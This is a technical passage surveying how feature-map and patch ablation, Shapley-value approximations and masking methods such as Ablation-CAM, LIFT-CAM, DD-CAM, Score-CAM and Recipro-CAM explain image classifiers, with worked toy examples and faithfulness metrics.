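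$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[\, y(P^\pi_k \cup \{k\}) - y(P^\pi_k) \,\Big].$$

Here $K$ is the number of maps, $\pi$ is an order, $P^\pi_k$ is the set of maps that return before map $k$ in that order, and $y(S)$ is the class score with only the maps in $S$ present. The average $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of map $k$. Three maps have six orders:

| Order of return | Map 1 adds | Map 2 adds | Map 3 adds |
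|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whichever copy returns first gets the full 2 points. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1. With map 2's 0.5, the total is 2.5, the full class score. (In general the values add up to the score minus whatever score the head gives with every map at zero, which is 0 here.)

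The ablation drop is the amount a map adds to the class score when it is restored after all the others. If 512 maps are restored one at a time, a given map comes last in only 1 of every 512 possible orders, yet Ablation-CAM bases the map's whole weight on that case.

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. A player who never changes the result gets nothing. Players with interchangeable roles get equal amounts. If the result is a weighted sum of two other results, each player's amount is the sum of its amounts for those results, with the same weights. The amounts add up to the total. The ablation drop, before division by the class score, has the first three properties but not the last. In the example with two copies, the drops add up to 0.5 instead of 2.5. In the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - 1)$, where removing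 either map reduced the score to zero, they added up to twice the score.

Removing map 1 from the full set doesn't change the score, while adding it to an empty set raises the score by 2. Its Shapley value of 1 is the average of these two changes, and no single experiment on this network produces it. Two independent maps that each added 1 point would have the same Shapley values. A heat map based on these values therefore shows the top row as important, but not that one of the two maps could be removed without changing the score.

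Computing the values exactly would require the class score for every subset of the maps. Since 512 maps have about $10^{154}$ subsets, any practical method has to approximate the values.

### DeepLIFT and LIFT-CAM

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT, which divides up the output in one backward pass. It compares the network's run on the actual input with its run on a chosen reference input. For each unit, it replaces the slope with a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output from the reference run divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as slopes do.

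Suppose the reference run sets all the maps to zero in the network with two copies. The hidden unit's input then changes by −4, from 1 in the reference run to −3 in the actual run, and its output changes by −1, from 1 to 0. The multiplier is $-1/-4 = 0.25$, although the slope is zero. Map 1 changes the unit's input by −2, which accounts for −0.5 of the change in its output. The score multiplies that output by −2, so map 1 contributes 1 point. Map 3 also contributes 1 and map 2 contributes 0.5. These three contributions equal the Shapley values.

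DeepLIFT also handles explosion. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, with $x$ just above 10. Multiplying the slope by the input gives $x$ a contribution of slightly more than 10, while DeepLIFT gives it only the small amount by which $x$ exceeds 10.

Jung and Oh applied the method to feature maps and called the result LIFT-CAM. They assign every map a variable that is 1 if the map is present and 0 if it is absent, and approximate the class score by a weighted sum of these variables. The weights of this sum then serve as map weights. They argue that the weights should be the maps' Shapley values, and they use DeepLIFT to approximate them:

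1. Run the head with the actual feature maps and with all of them set to zero.
2. Send the multipliers back from the class score to the feature maps.
3. Add up the contributions of all the cells in each map and use the total as the map weight.

The remaining steps are the same as for any heat map of this type. Jung and Oh point out that Ablation-CAM also approximates Shapley values within the same framework, but needs a forward pass for every feature map.

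DeepLIFT does not always agree with Shapley values either. If the averages of the two copies were 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, either copy alone would still keep the hidden unit off, so each would still have a Shapley value of 1, but DeepLIFT would assign them 1.5 and 0.5, in proportion to their activations.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a worse case, a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs by computing $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. With inputs of 3 and 2, the output is 2. DeepLIFT's basic rule and integrated gradients both assign the full 2 to the second input and nothing to the first. But removing either input would reduce the output to zero, and the Shapley values are 1 and 1. The ablation drops are 2 and 2. Their total is twice the output, but rescaling removes that factor, so ablation gets the proportions right.

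A second rule, RevealCancel, corrects this by handling the positive and negative changes to a unit's input separately. It averages their effects over the two possible orders, which amounts to a small Shapley calculation inside each unit. LIFT-CAM uses the basic rule because it is easier to implement, so it fails in the same way.

Both kinds of dependence appeared when Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. They planted copies of two short patterns in the sequences, and one of the network's tasks was to detect whether both were present. Integrated gradients and the basic rule occasionally missed the importance of one pattern for this task. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected the error and, when a sequence contained several copies of that pattern, spread the importance across all of them.

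### How close ablation comes to Shapley values in VGG-16

Jung and Oh also measured how much the difference matters in trained networks. They used the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet, Pascal VOC and COCO, another collection of photographs that often show several objects. For each photograph, they estimated the Shapley values by adding the maps in 10,000 random orders, which takes about five million additions. In their supplement, repeated estimates of this size agree almost perfectly.

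They then compared each method's map weights with these estimates by cosine similarity. It is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, and it ignores any common positive factor, as the rescaled heat map does. The figures are averages over 500 photographs from each collection:

| Method | ImageNet | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.924 | 0.918 |
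| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.908 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.441 | 0.404 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.350 | 0.327 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.157 | 0.181 |

Score-CAM masks the photograph with each feature map and bases that map's weight on the class score for the masked photograph. A softmax over these scores makes every weight positive, whereas Shapley values can be negative.

LIFT-CAM comes closest to the Shapley values and needs only one backward pass. Ablation-CAM is close behind, especially on ImageNet. In the toy network with two copies, the similarity between the ablation drops and the Shapley values is only 0.33, so that kind of redundancy can't be typical of this layer.

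We can roughly estimate how much ablation might miss. If it gave some maps exactly the right weight and all the others zero, a similarity of 0.972 would mean that the missed maps accounted for about 6% of the sum of the squared Shapley values. The share would be about 21% on Pascal VOC and about 18% on COCO.

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights, so ablation could miss many weakly contributing maps without lowering the similarity much. The measure also can't detect redundancy that affects all maps equally. If every map had a partial copy and every drop were half as large as it should be, the similarity would still be 1. This wouldn't affect the rescaled heat map, but it would matter to anyone measuring the layer's redundancy.

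Fu and colleagues found that the ablation drops in VGG-16 on ImageNet added up to the class score with an average error of 14.5%. The error in the toy network with two copies is 80%. Heavy redundancy throughout the VGG-16 layer therefore looks unlikely, although maps that depend on each other could raise the total and partly hide a shortfall caused by copies.

Ablation-CAM's similarity is lower because the drops in score are too small for some maps and too large for others. Jung and Oh blame the fact that its weights don't add up to the score, but this can't be the whole explanation, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the total.

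In the Pascal VOC and COCO networks, a feature map's effect depends heavily on which other maps are present. The supplement compares pairs of weight estimates, each made from a single random order of the maps. If every map always added the same amount, the two estimates would be identical. Their average similarity is 0.876 on ImageNet, but only 0.384 on Pascal VOC and 0.444 on COCO.

Ablation still does well there. If two random orders deviate independently from the Shapley values, the similarity of one order to those values is roughly the square root of the similarity between the two orders, or 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.62 on Pascal VOC. Ablation-CAM needs about as many runs as one order and reaches 0.972 and 0.888. Some of the variation between orders may arise because a random order adds most maps to a network that is missing many others, which is an unnatural state.

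These results apply to one layer of one type of network. LIFT-CAM's similarity on ImageNet falls from 0.980 at that layer to 0.924 and then 0.879 at the two convolutional layers before it. Jung and Oh did not repeat that test for Ablation-CAM. Training also matters. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that dropout spreads the evidence for a class over many maps.

With a linear head, each map adds its own amount to the score regardless of which other maps are present, so one copy can't make up for the removal of another. Jung and Oh prove that LIFT-CAM weights are proportional to the Shapley values in this case and note that Ablation-CAM also recovers them. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the two methods produce the same heat map, and LIFT-CAM's only advantage is speed.

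### Why Grad-CAM's similarity is so low

Grad-CAM's 0.489 is weaker evidence against gradients than it looks, because it comes from comparing two different quantities. A Shapley value is the number of points a map contributes, whereas a Grad-CAM weight is a slope that still has to be multiplied by the activations.

In the earlier example of a linear head, the two maps contribute 2 and 0.5 points, but their slopes are equal. The cosine similarity between contributions and slopes is therefore only 0.86, even though Grad-CAM's heat map is exactly right. The similarity can fall further as the maps' average activations differ more.

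The result for XGrad-CAM supports this explanation. Its similarity to the Shapley values on ImageNet is only 0.406, lower than Grad-CAM's. Yet Fu and colleagues found that its contributions, the weights multiplied by the activations, came within 8.5% of the ablation drops, which have a similarity of 0.972 to the Shapley values. XGrad-CAM would probably have scored far higher if Jung and Oh had compared these contributions with the Shapley values.

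Using Shapley values as map weights also counts activation strength twice, as the published Ablation-CAM formula does. In the network with two copies, the corner is again an eighth as bright as a top cell instead of half as bright. Dividing each Shapley value by the sum of the map's activations would correct this, but LIFT-CAM omits the division. LIFT-CAM still did slightly better than Ablation-CAM on most of Jung and Oh's benchmarks.

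### Sharing the score among positions

A heat map is meant to show places, so one can also treat the places as the players, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* and Zheng and colleagues both do. Each player is then one position in the grid, together with the activations of all the feature maps there. Removing a position removes the activations of all redundant copies there at once.

Redundancy can still arise between positions. In the toy network, removing the top left cell from all the maps reduces the averages of maps 1 and 3 to 1 each, but the activations in the top right cell are still enough to keep the hidden unit off. The Shapley values of the positions account for this correctly, with 1 for each top cell, 0.5 for the bottom right corner and 0 for the empty cell. They form a heat map directly, so no activation counts twice.

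A 7×7 grid has only 49 positions, but that is still too many for an exact calculation. Zheng and colleagues sample random orders, which takes many runs of the head. ShapleyCAM, the method proposed in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, avoids them by approximating the output near the actual input with a quadratic function. For such a function the Shapley values have a closed form. Let $U$ be the output to explain, $X$ the list of all activations, and $H$ the table of second derivatives of $U$. The value of position $j$ is then approximately

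$$\phi_j \approx \sum_k A^k_j \left( \frac{\partial U}{\partial A^k_j} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[X^\top H]^k_j \right).$$

ShapleyCAM averages the expression in brackets over the positions in each map and uses the average as that map's weight. A variant keeps a separate value for each position. Leaving out the second derivatives turns ShapleyCAM into Grad-CAM and the variant into HiResCAM.

The correction can detect redundancy if the output curves smoothly. For example, if two positions have activations of 1 and the output is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, either position alone gives an output of 1, as do both together. Both slopes and both ablation drops are zero, but the mixed second derivative is −1, so the correction gives each position $-\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) = 0.5$, its exact Shapley value.

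A ReLU head has no such curvature, so in the toy network ShapleyCAM leaves the top row as dark as Grad-CAM does. ShapleyCAM's main practical advantage is speed. It took 40 minutes to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs on ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and over 32 hours for Score-CAM.

### DD-CAM: a small set that preserves the prediction

In DD-CAM, Khadka and colleagues handle redundancy by discarding maps until those that remain are only just enough for the network to predict the same class, instead of dividing the score among all the maps. They call a set of maps sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all the other maps are set to zero. A sufficient set is 1-minimal if removing any one of its maps changes the prediction.

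The search procedure comes from delta debugging, a technique for finding the part of a program's input that makes the program crash. It starts with all the maps and splits them into two groups. If the prediction holds without one group, the algorithm discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it splits the maps into smaller groups, down to single maps if necessary. It stops when removing any one of the remaining maps would change the prediction.

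Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with eight maps, of which the network needs only 2 and 4:

| Maps remaining | Groups tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1–4 and 5–8 | Discard 5–8 |
| 1 to 4 | 1–2 and 3–4 | Neither can go, so split further |
| 1 to 4 | Single maps | Discard 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2–3 and 4 | Neither can go, so split further |
| 2, 3, 4 | Single maps | Discard 3 |
| 2, 4 | 2 and 4 | Neither can go, so stop |

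The number of tests DD-CAM runs grows roughly as $M \log M$ for $M$ maps in favourable cases and as $M^2$ in the worst case. On the VGG networks, it took 1.83 seconds per image, compared with 1.20 for Ablation-CAM. Finding the smallest sufficient set would be computationally intractable, so DD-CAM finds a 1-minimal one instead.

In the toy network with two copies, suppose the only rival class always scores 1.5. Map 1 or map 3 alone gives the first class a score of 2, which is enough to win. The algorithm discards map 2 and one of the copies, then measures the ablation drop of the surviving copy. That drop is now 2 because the other copy is no longer there to make up for the removal. The top row, black under Ablation-CAM, becomes the brightest part of the heat map.

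However, the corner disappears, because the prediction stays the same without map 2, even though that map adds half a point to the score. DD-CAM keeps only the evidence that is enough for the decision and leaves out evidence that just makes it more secure. It mostly did better than Ablation-CAM on the benchmarks of Khadka and colleagues.

For linear heads, Khadka and colleagues shorten the search by testing each map once, in sequence, and permanently discarding any that the prediction doesn't need. They claim that this also guarantees a 1-minimal set, but the guarantee can fail when some maps count against the class. Suppose that three maps change the class's lead over its only rival by +1, +3 and −3.5, for a total lead of 0.5. The algorithm keeps maps 1 and 2 because removing either would put the class behind. It then discards map 3, which increases the lead to 4. Map 1 is now unnecessary,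 since map 2 alone gives a lead of 3, but the algorithm doesn't test it again. Repeating the pass until no more maps can be removed would solve the problem.

Often several sets are 1-minimal, and Khadka and colleagues say that DD-CAM finds one of them and bases the explanation on it. If the maps are exact copies, the choice of set doesn't change the heat map. But suppose that one map responds to a dog's face and another to its body, and that either is enough for the prediction "boxer". DD-CAM would highlight the face or the body, and the reader would not learn that the other would also have been enough. This can happen with a linear head too, because two maps that add separately to a class's score may each be enough to make that class win.

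The set the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tests the groups, and therefore on how the feature maps are numbered. Renumbering the maps and the matching weights in the head leaves every output of the network unchanged, but it can move the bright region from the dog's face to its body.

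## What counts as removing a feature map

Ablation-CAM, LIFT-CAM and DD-CAM all represent a missing feature map by zeros. The head can't run with a gap in its input, so nobody can strictly delete a map, only put other numbers in its place. Every ablation drop is therefore a comparison between the actual map and some replacement $R$:

$$d_k(R) = y^c(A^k) - y^c(R),$$

where all the other maps stay as they are. In a linear head, the drop is $w^c_k (m_k - r)$, with $r$ the average of the replacement.

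The choice of $r$ can reverse the order of the maps. Suppose a linear head has weights of 1 and no constant, and two maps have averages of 2 and 0.5. Replacing each map with zeros gives drops of 2 and 0.5. If the maps average 1.8 and 0.1 over a large collection of photographs, replacing each with its collection average gives drops of 0.2 and 0.4, so the second map now matters more. Both calculations are valid, but the first pair of drops adds up to the class score of 2.5, while the second adds up to 0.6, the amount by which this photograph's score exceeds the average score of 1.9.

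### The case for zero

After a ReLU, a filter that detects nothing in the image produces a map of zeros. Khadka and colleagues therefore call zero a "natural reference value", an idea they credit to Desai and Ramaswamy. They contrast this with masking the photograph, where a neutral value is hard to define. Black pixels, for example, can be evidence for the class "black cat".

Morcos and colleagues compared setting maps to zero with the main alternative, setting them to their average over the training images, calculated separately for each cell. As they removed more and more maps from their CIFAR-10 networks, zeros did significantly less damage. They add that researchers who prune networks, removing parts to make them smaller, generally use zero as well.

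### Unfamiliar states in the head

A single cell is often zero, but some maps are rarely zero everywhere. Setting such a map to zero gives the head an input unlike any it had in training. For example, suppose that the saturated toy network, with a score of $2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1) + m_2$, was trained only on photographs in which $m_1$ was between 1.5 and 3. The hidden unit was off for all of them, so training did not constrain its outgoing weight to be 2. If that weight were 20, the network would give the same output for every training photograph, but the ablation drop for map 1 would be 20 instead of 2. The brightest region of the heat map would therefore depend on a weight that had no effect on those outputs.

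Whether we should call a flat gradient saturation also depends on the values $m_1$ takes in practice. If $m_1$ is sometimes zero, Grad-CAM's weight of zero for map 1 misses a real effect. If $m_1$ never falls below 1.5, the flat gradient correctly describes the network's behaviour over the whole range it encounters.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can harm a network's output. Deletion removes the information that the original value carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may conflict so badly with the remaining activations that later layers produce nonsense. Importance should be measured by the effect of deletion alone, but the measured drop includes the effects of both.

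### Averages, other photographs and optimal constants

Replacing a map with its average is meant to keep the head's input closer to what it usually receives. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this with the filters of convolutional networks, fixing a filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. This blocks the information passing through the filter but preserves the average signal that the next layer receives, which setting the output to zero would not. Even so, when they ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by Shapley value and fixed the top 20, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74% to 8%. Fixing 20 random filters made no difference.

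Resample ablation instead replaces the map with the same map from a different, randomly chosen photograph. The new values are realistic for that map, though not necessarily in combination with the other maps.

Li and Janson propose a third alternative, optimal ablation. It uses the constant that lets the network reproduce its original outputs as closely as possible, averaged over many inputs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big).$$

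Here $M(X)$ is the network's normal output for input $X$, $M(X; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the search starts from the average and improves it by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller average loss than $a^*$, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better than the best constant in it. If zero gives a larger loss than $a^*$, the excess must come from spoofing, because both replacements delete the same information.

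The four replacements can disagree even in the toy network. Suppose that $m_1$ is 2 in half of the photographs and 0 in the other half, while $m_2$ is always 0.5. The score is then 2.5 or 0.5. For a photograph with a score of 2.5, replacing map 1 gives:

| Replacement for map 1 | New $m_1$ | Drop in score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | What if the filter had found nothing? |
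| Average over the photographs | 1 | 0 | What if the map had its average strength? |
| Map from a random photograph | 0 or 2 | 1 on average | What if the map came from another picture? |
| Optimal constant | 0.5 | 1 | How well can the network do without this map's information? |

The optimal constant here minimises the squared difference in class score and gives a score of 1.5, halfway between the two normal scores. The average doesn't reveal the map's effect because the hidden unit stays off at $m_1 = 1$. None of these photographs has that value, so an average is not necessarily a familiar state either.

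Li and Janson measured the disagreement in GPT-2 small, a language model. Their prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated its attention heads and its MLP blocks (small fully connected networks between the attention layers) one at a time. Their standard of comparison was counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names and so removes little except the information relevant to the task.

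| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from this replacement (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random other input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, then, almost 90% of the damage from zeros was spoofing. The correlation of 0.590 is more worrying for a heat map because it means that zeros also change the order of the components. If zeros inflated the damage equally everywhere, its size would not matter for the heat map.

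Other work on language models also questions the use of zero as a replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero as too aggressive because zeroing the rest of the model meant keeping more components to preserve good performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats its main experiments with averages as a check.

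These findings contradict those of Morcos and colleagues, probably because the layers differ. The attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 add their outputs to a shared running total without a ReLU, so an output of zero doesn't specifically mean that a component found nothing, whereas in VGG-16 it does. The evidence from language models is therefore a weak argument against using zero at VGG-16's last convolutional layer, but a stronger one against using it in layers without a ReLU.

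Optimal constants would be practical to compute for heat maps. Each feature map needs a separate optimisation, but the constants don't depend on the individual photograph, so one set would serve for all later explanations. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, lets users supply any replacement value for a layer and defaults to zero.

### Negative activations and a library's departure from the paper

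Some networks use activation functions that allow negative outputs. The function in EfficientNet, for example, has a minimum of about −0.28. Zero is then above the minimum, so setting a map to zero can increase its activations.

Suppose a map has two cells. The left cell contains 1, where the filter's pattern is present, and the right cell contains −3, the filter's usual output where the pattern is missing. The map's average, $m$, is −1, and the map contributes $2m$ to the class score. If the pattern were missing from both cells, the average would be −3 and the score 4 points lower, so the pattern is evidence for the class. But replacing the map with zeros raises its average from −1 to 0 and the score by 2 points. The ablation drop is therefore −2, as if the map were evidence against the class.

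To make the heat map, we then multiply the activations by this negative weight. If we leave out the division by the class score, the left cell gets −2 × 1 = −2 and the right cell gets −2 × −3 = 6. After the final ReLU, only the right cell is bright, even though the filter did not detect its pattern there.

The open-source library pytorch-grad-cam, on which Khadka and colleagues based their comparison, treats such layers differently from the Ablation-CAM paper. If the smallest activation in the layer is exactly zero, the code in its file *ablation layer* sets the ablated map to zero. Otherwise, it fills the map with the smallest activation minus 10 million. A comment in the code describes this use of very negative values when activations can be negative as "deviating from the paper". For the object detector Faster R-CNN, the replacement is always −1000.

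In a linear head, the drop becomes approximately $w^c_k(m_k + 10{,}000{,}000)$. The map's average $m_k$ no longer matters, so the weights are almost proportional to $w^c_k$. This would reduce Ablation-CAM to CAM, which is a good method for a linear head.

However, the code processes the ablations in batches and looks up the smallest activation again for each map, after it has already inserted −10 million for the first. The second map therefore gets about −20 million, the third −30 million and, with the default batch size of 32, the last −320 million. Two maps with the same connection to the class can differ in weight by a factor of 32 because of their places in the batch. Results from this code on EfficientNet-B0, one of the networks that Khadka and colleagues tested, would not be results for the published method. It is unclear whether their version of the code had this problem.

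With a nonlinear head, the result is harder to predict but depends little on the photograph. An input of −10 million overwhelms a hidden unit's other inputs, so each unit either switches off or produces an enormous output.

### Score-CAM: keeping a region instead of removing a map

One can also avoid replacing feature maps altogether and work on the photograph. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, use each feature map as a mask:

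1. Run the network on the photograph and store the feature maps.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a mask $H_k$.
3. Multiply the photograph $X$ by the mask, pixel by pixel, so that only the region where the map is active stays visible.
4. Run the whole network on the masked photograph and subtract the score of a baseline image $X_b$, which is all zeros.
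5. Turn the results for all the maps into weights with a softmax, then add up the weighted maps and apply ReLU.

In symbols, with $f^c$ for the output for class $c$,

$$S_k = f^c(X \circ H_k) - f^c(X_b), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}.$$

The baseline score has no effect on these weights. It is the same for every map, so the factor $\exp(-f^c(X_b))$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The final ReLU also has no effect if the feature maps contain no negative values, because all the weights are positive.

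The paper is inconsistent about whether $f^c$ is the class score or the class probability, and the choice greatly affects the weights. It defines the network's output as a probability distribution but labels $f^c$ as the logit in a comment in its algorithm. With class scores, masked photographs scoring 10 and 7 give weights in the ratio $e^3$, about 20 to 1. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so no map could get more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another, and the heat map would look similar for every class.

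Wang and colleagues find that the softmax over the maps helps separate classes. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the heat map for the cat covered both animals without the softmax and only the cat with it. This fits the arithmetic for class scores, because the exponential suppresses all but the highest-scoring masks.

Score-CAM tests whether a region is enough to produce the class, whereas Ablation-CAM tests whether the network can produce the class without a given map. We can compare keeping and removing directly by applying both to the feature maps of two toy networks. The first is the network with two redundant copies, whose score is $2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1 - m_3) + m_2$. The second has a score of $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - 1) + 0.3\,m_3$, with all three averages equal to 1, so maps 1 and 2 raise the score only when both are present.

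| Network | Feature map | Drop when removed | Score when kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | 1 and 3, each | 0 | 2 |
| Redundant copies | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maps that need each other | 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0 |
| Maps that need each other | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In both networks, the two tests rank the maps in opposite orders. In the Shapley calculation, removing a map corresponds to adding it back last, and keeping only that map corresponds to adding it back first.

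Score-CAM isolates a map less cleanly than the table does, because the masked photograph passes through all the filters again and every map that responds to the visible region contributes to the result. If the activations of two maps differ only by a scale factor, the maps get identical masks and therefore identical weights, even if one supports the class and the other counts against it. Rescaling also gives a barely active map as strong a mask as a highly active one.

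This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument against Grad-CAM. They show three maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight highlights an animal's head, but it produces the smallest increase in score when only its region stays visible. They call this false confidence and suggest that averaged or vanishing gradients may be responsible. But a map can contribute a lot to the full photograph's score even if its region alone is not enough to identify the class, as is true of maps 1 and 2 in the second network.

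Masking the photograph also puts the network in unfamiliar states, since a dog's head fading into a uniform background is not a typical training image. Masking takes more computation than ablation because each mask requires a pass through the convolutional layers as well as the classification head.

### Recipro-CAM: keeping one position

*Recipro-CAM* (Byun and Lee, 2022) masks the stored feature maps by position. It keeps the activations of all the maps at one position in the grid, sets every other position to zero, and runs the head. The resulting class probability is the heat map's value at that position. The method repeats this for each position and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, without using map weights or a weighted sum.

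A 7×7 grid needs 49 runs of the head, compared with 2048 ablations for ResNet-50. Byun and Lee report that Recipro-CAM is about as fast as Grad-CAM and about 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

For a linear head, keeping one position gives a class score of

$$\frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} + b^c,$$

which is CAM's value for that cell, divided by $Z$, plus a constant. Rescaling removes both the division and the constant. If Byun and Lee used class scores, their heat map for ResNet-50 would thus be exactly CAM's without the ReLU. Because they use probabilities, it also reflects the evidence for other classes.

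When the head is nonlinear, Recipro-CAM has the same weakness as any test that keeps parts in isolation. In the saturated toy network with two maps, either of the top cells is enough to keep the hidden unit off, so each gets the full 2 points when kept alone, while the bottom right corner gets 0.5. After rescaling, the corner is a quarter as bright as a top cell, although it contributes half as much to the score. A position that matters only in combination with another would stay dark.

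### The choice of layer

Removing a feature map also means different things at different points in the network, even when those points are close together. In ResNet-50, each block adds its result to its input and then applies ReLU. Suppose a cell receives 3 from the earlier blocks and the last block adds 1, for a total of 4. Setting the map to zero after the addition removes all 4, while setting it to zero inside the block, just before the addition, removes only the 1 that the block contributed.

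The value inside the block can also be negative. If the earlier blocks supply 3 and the last block adds −1, the cell contains 2, and zeroing the last block's contribution raises it to 3. Zero is still a reasonable replacement here because the block then leaves its input unchanged. But with pytorch-grad-cam's very negative value, the sum would be far below zero and the ReLU would turn it into 0, so the ablation would also remove what the earlier blocks supplied.

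Wang and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer for Score-CAM but allow any other. Methods that alter the feature maps face an extra problem in earlier layers, because more convolutional filters then process the altered maps. A single active cell surrounded by zeros, as in Recipro-CAM, may resemble a spot or an edge and trigger responses in those filters that the photograph did not cause.

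### Channels and patches in vision transformers

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 represents each of the 196 patches of a 224×224 photograph as a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a class token, from which the head calculates the class scores. The attention layers pass information between the tokens. Eshghi and colleagues point out that the difference from a convolutional network goes beyond format, because convolution builds locality into a network whereas attention connects distant patches.

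The two obvious units to remove are now a channel and a patch. A channel is one of the 768 numbers, taken across all the tokens. Its values for the patches, arranged in a 14×14 grid, resemble a feature map, so Ablation-CAM's formula still applies. Removing a patch means removing all 768 of its numbers, and the resulting score drop already corresponds to a place in the photograph.

The pytorch-grad-cam code also uses very negative numbers to remove channels from transformers, because the channels' values are usually negative in many places. Transformers repeatedly normalise each token, rescaling its numbers to a fixed average and spread. If the code ablates a channel at the start of the last block, the huge value spreads through the attention layer and outweighs the rest of the class token at the next normalisation. The score after the removal then hardly depends on the photograph, so ranking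 the channels by how much the score drops gives nearly the same order for every photograph of a class.

*ViT-ReciproCAM* (Byun and Lee, 2023) instead keeps a 3×3 group of patches, with the highest weight on the centre patch, and sets the other patches to zero. It does this to the tokens after the first normalisation in the last block. DD-CAM removes patches at the same point. Both methods leave the class token intact.

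Khadka and colleagues write that zeroing ensures that the last attention layer operates only on the selected patches, but this is not quite true. A zeroed patch still enters the softmax that divides up the class token's attention, with a value of 0. If one remaining patch has a value of 2 and the class token and the 195 zeroed patches each have 0, the remaining patch gets

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 196} \approx 3.6\%$$

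of the attention. Deleting the zeroed patches from the calculation would raise its share to 88%. Unlike a feature map in a convolutional network, a patch can really be left out, because attention works with any number of tokens.

The class token creates a further difficulty because, by the last block, it already contains information from the patches in all the earlier blocks. Removing a patch at the last block doesn't erase that information, so a patch may have been essential to the decision and still produce almost no drop. Removing patches after the last block would be useless, since the head uses only the class token and every drop would be zero. Removing them earlier would capture more of their influence, but the remaining blocks would have to process a set of tokens unlike any they were trained on.

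## Faithfulness: tests of whether the heat map shows what the model used

A heat map is faithful if it shows what the network used, which may not be the object itself. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise tumours in X-rays from a small cross that happens to appear at the bottom of every positive image. A faithful map would highlight the cross, but a human judge would probably call that map bad.

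For a network trained on ordinary photographs, nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by hiding or revealing parts of the photograph according to the map and recording how the network's output changes.

### The measures on one photograph

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.80 for "boxer", and we want to test a heat map for that class. We first turn the map into a mask. A soft mask multiplies each pixel by the map's value at that point, so a pixel where the map's value is 0.5 becomes half as bright. A hard mask keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the 20% with the highest map values, and blacks out the rest.

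If masking lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.80 = 25%. The average drop is the mean drop over many photographs, and lower is better. If masking raises the probability, say to 0.90, the drop counts as zero. Increase in confidence is the share of photographs whose probability rises. The win rate compares two methods on each photograph. If a second method's mask lowers the probability to 0.50, its drop is 37.5% and the first method wins.

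All three measures keep the regions that the map highlights. The average drop in deletion, which Jung and Oh proposed, instead inverts the soft mask, so the highlighted regions go dark. If the probability then falls from 0.8 to 0.32, the drop is 60%. A larger drop is better on this measure.

Insertion and deletion curves use hard masks of increasing size. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the map ranks highest. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order.

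| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Probability during insertion | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.600 |

A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

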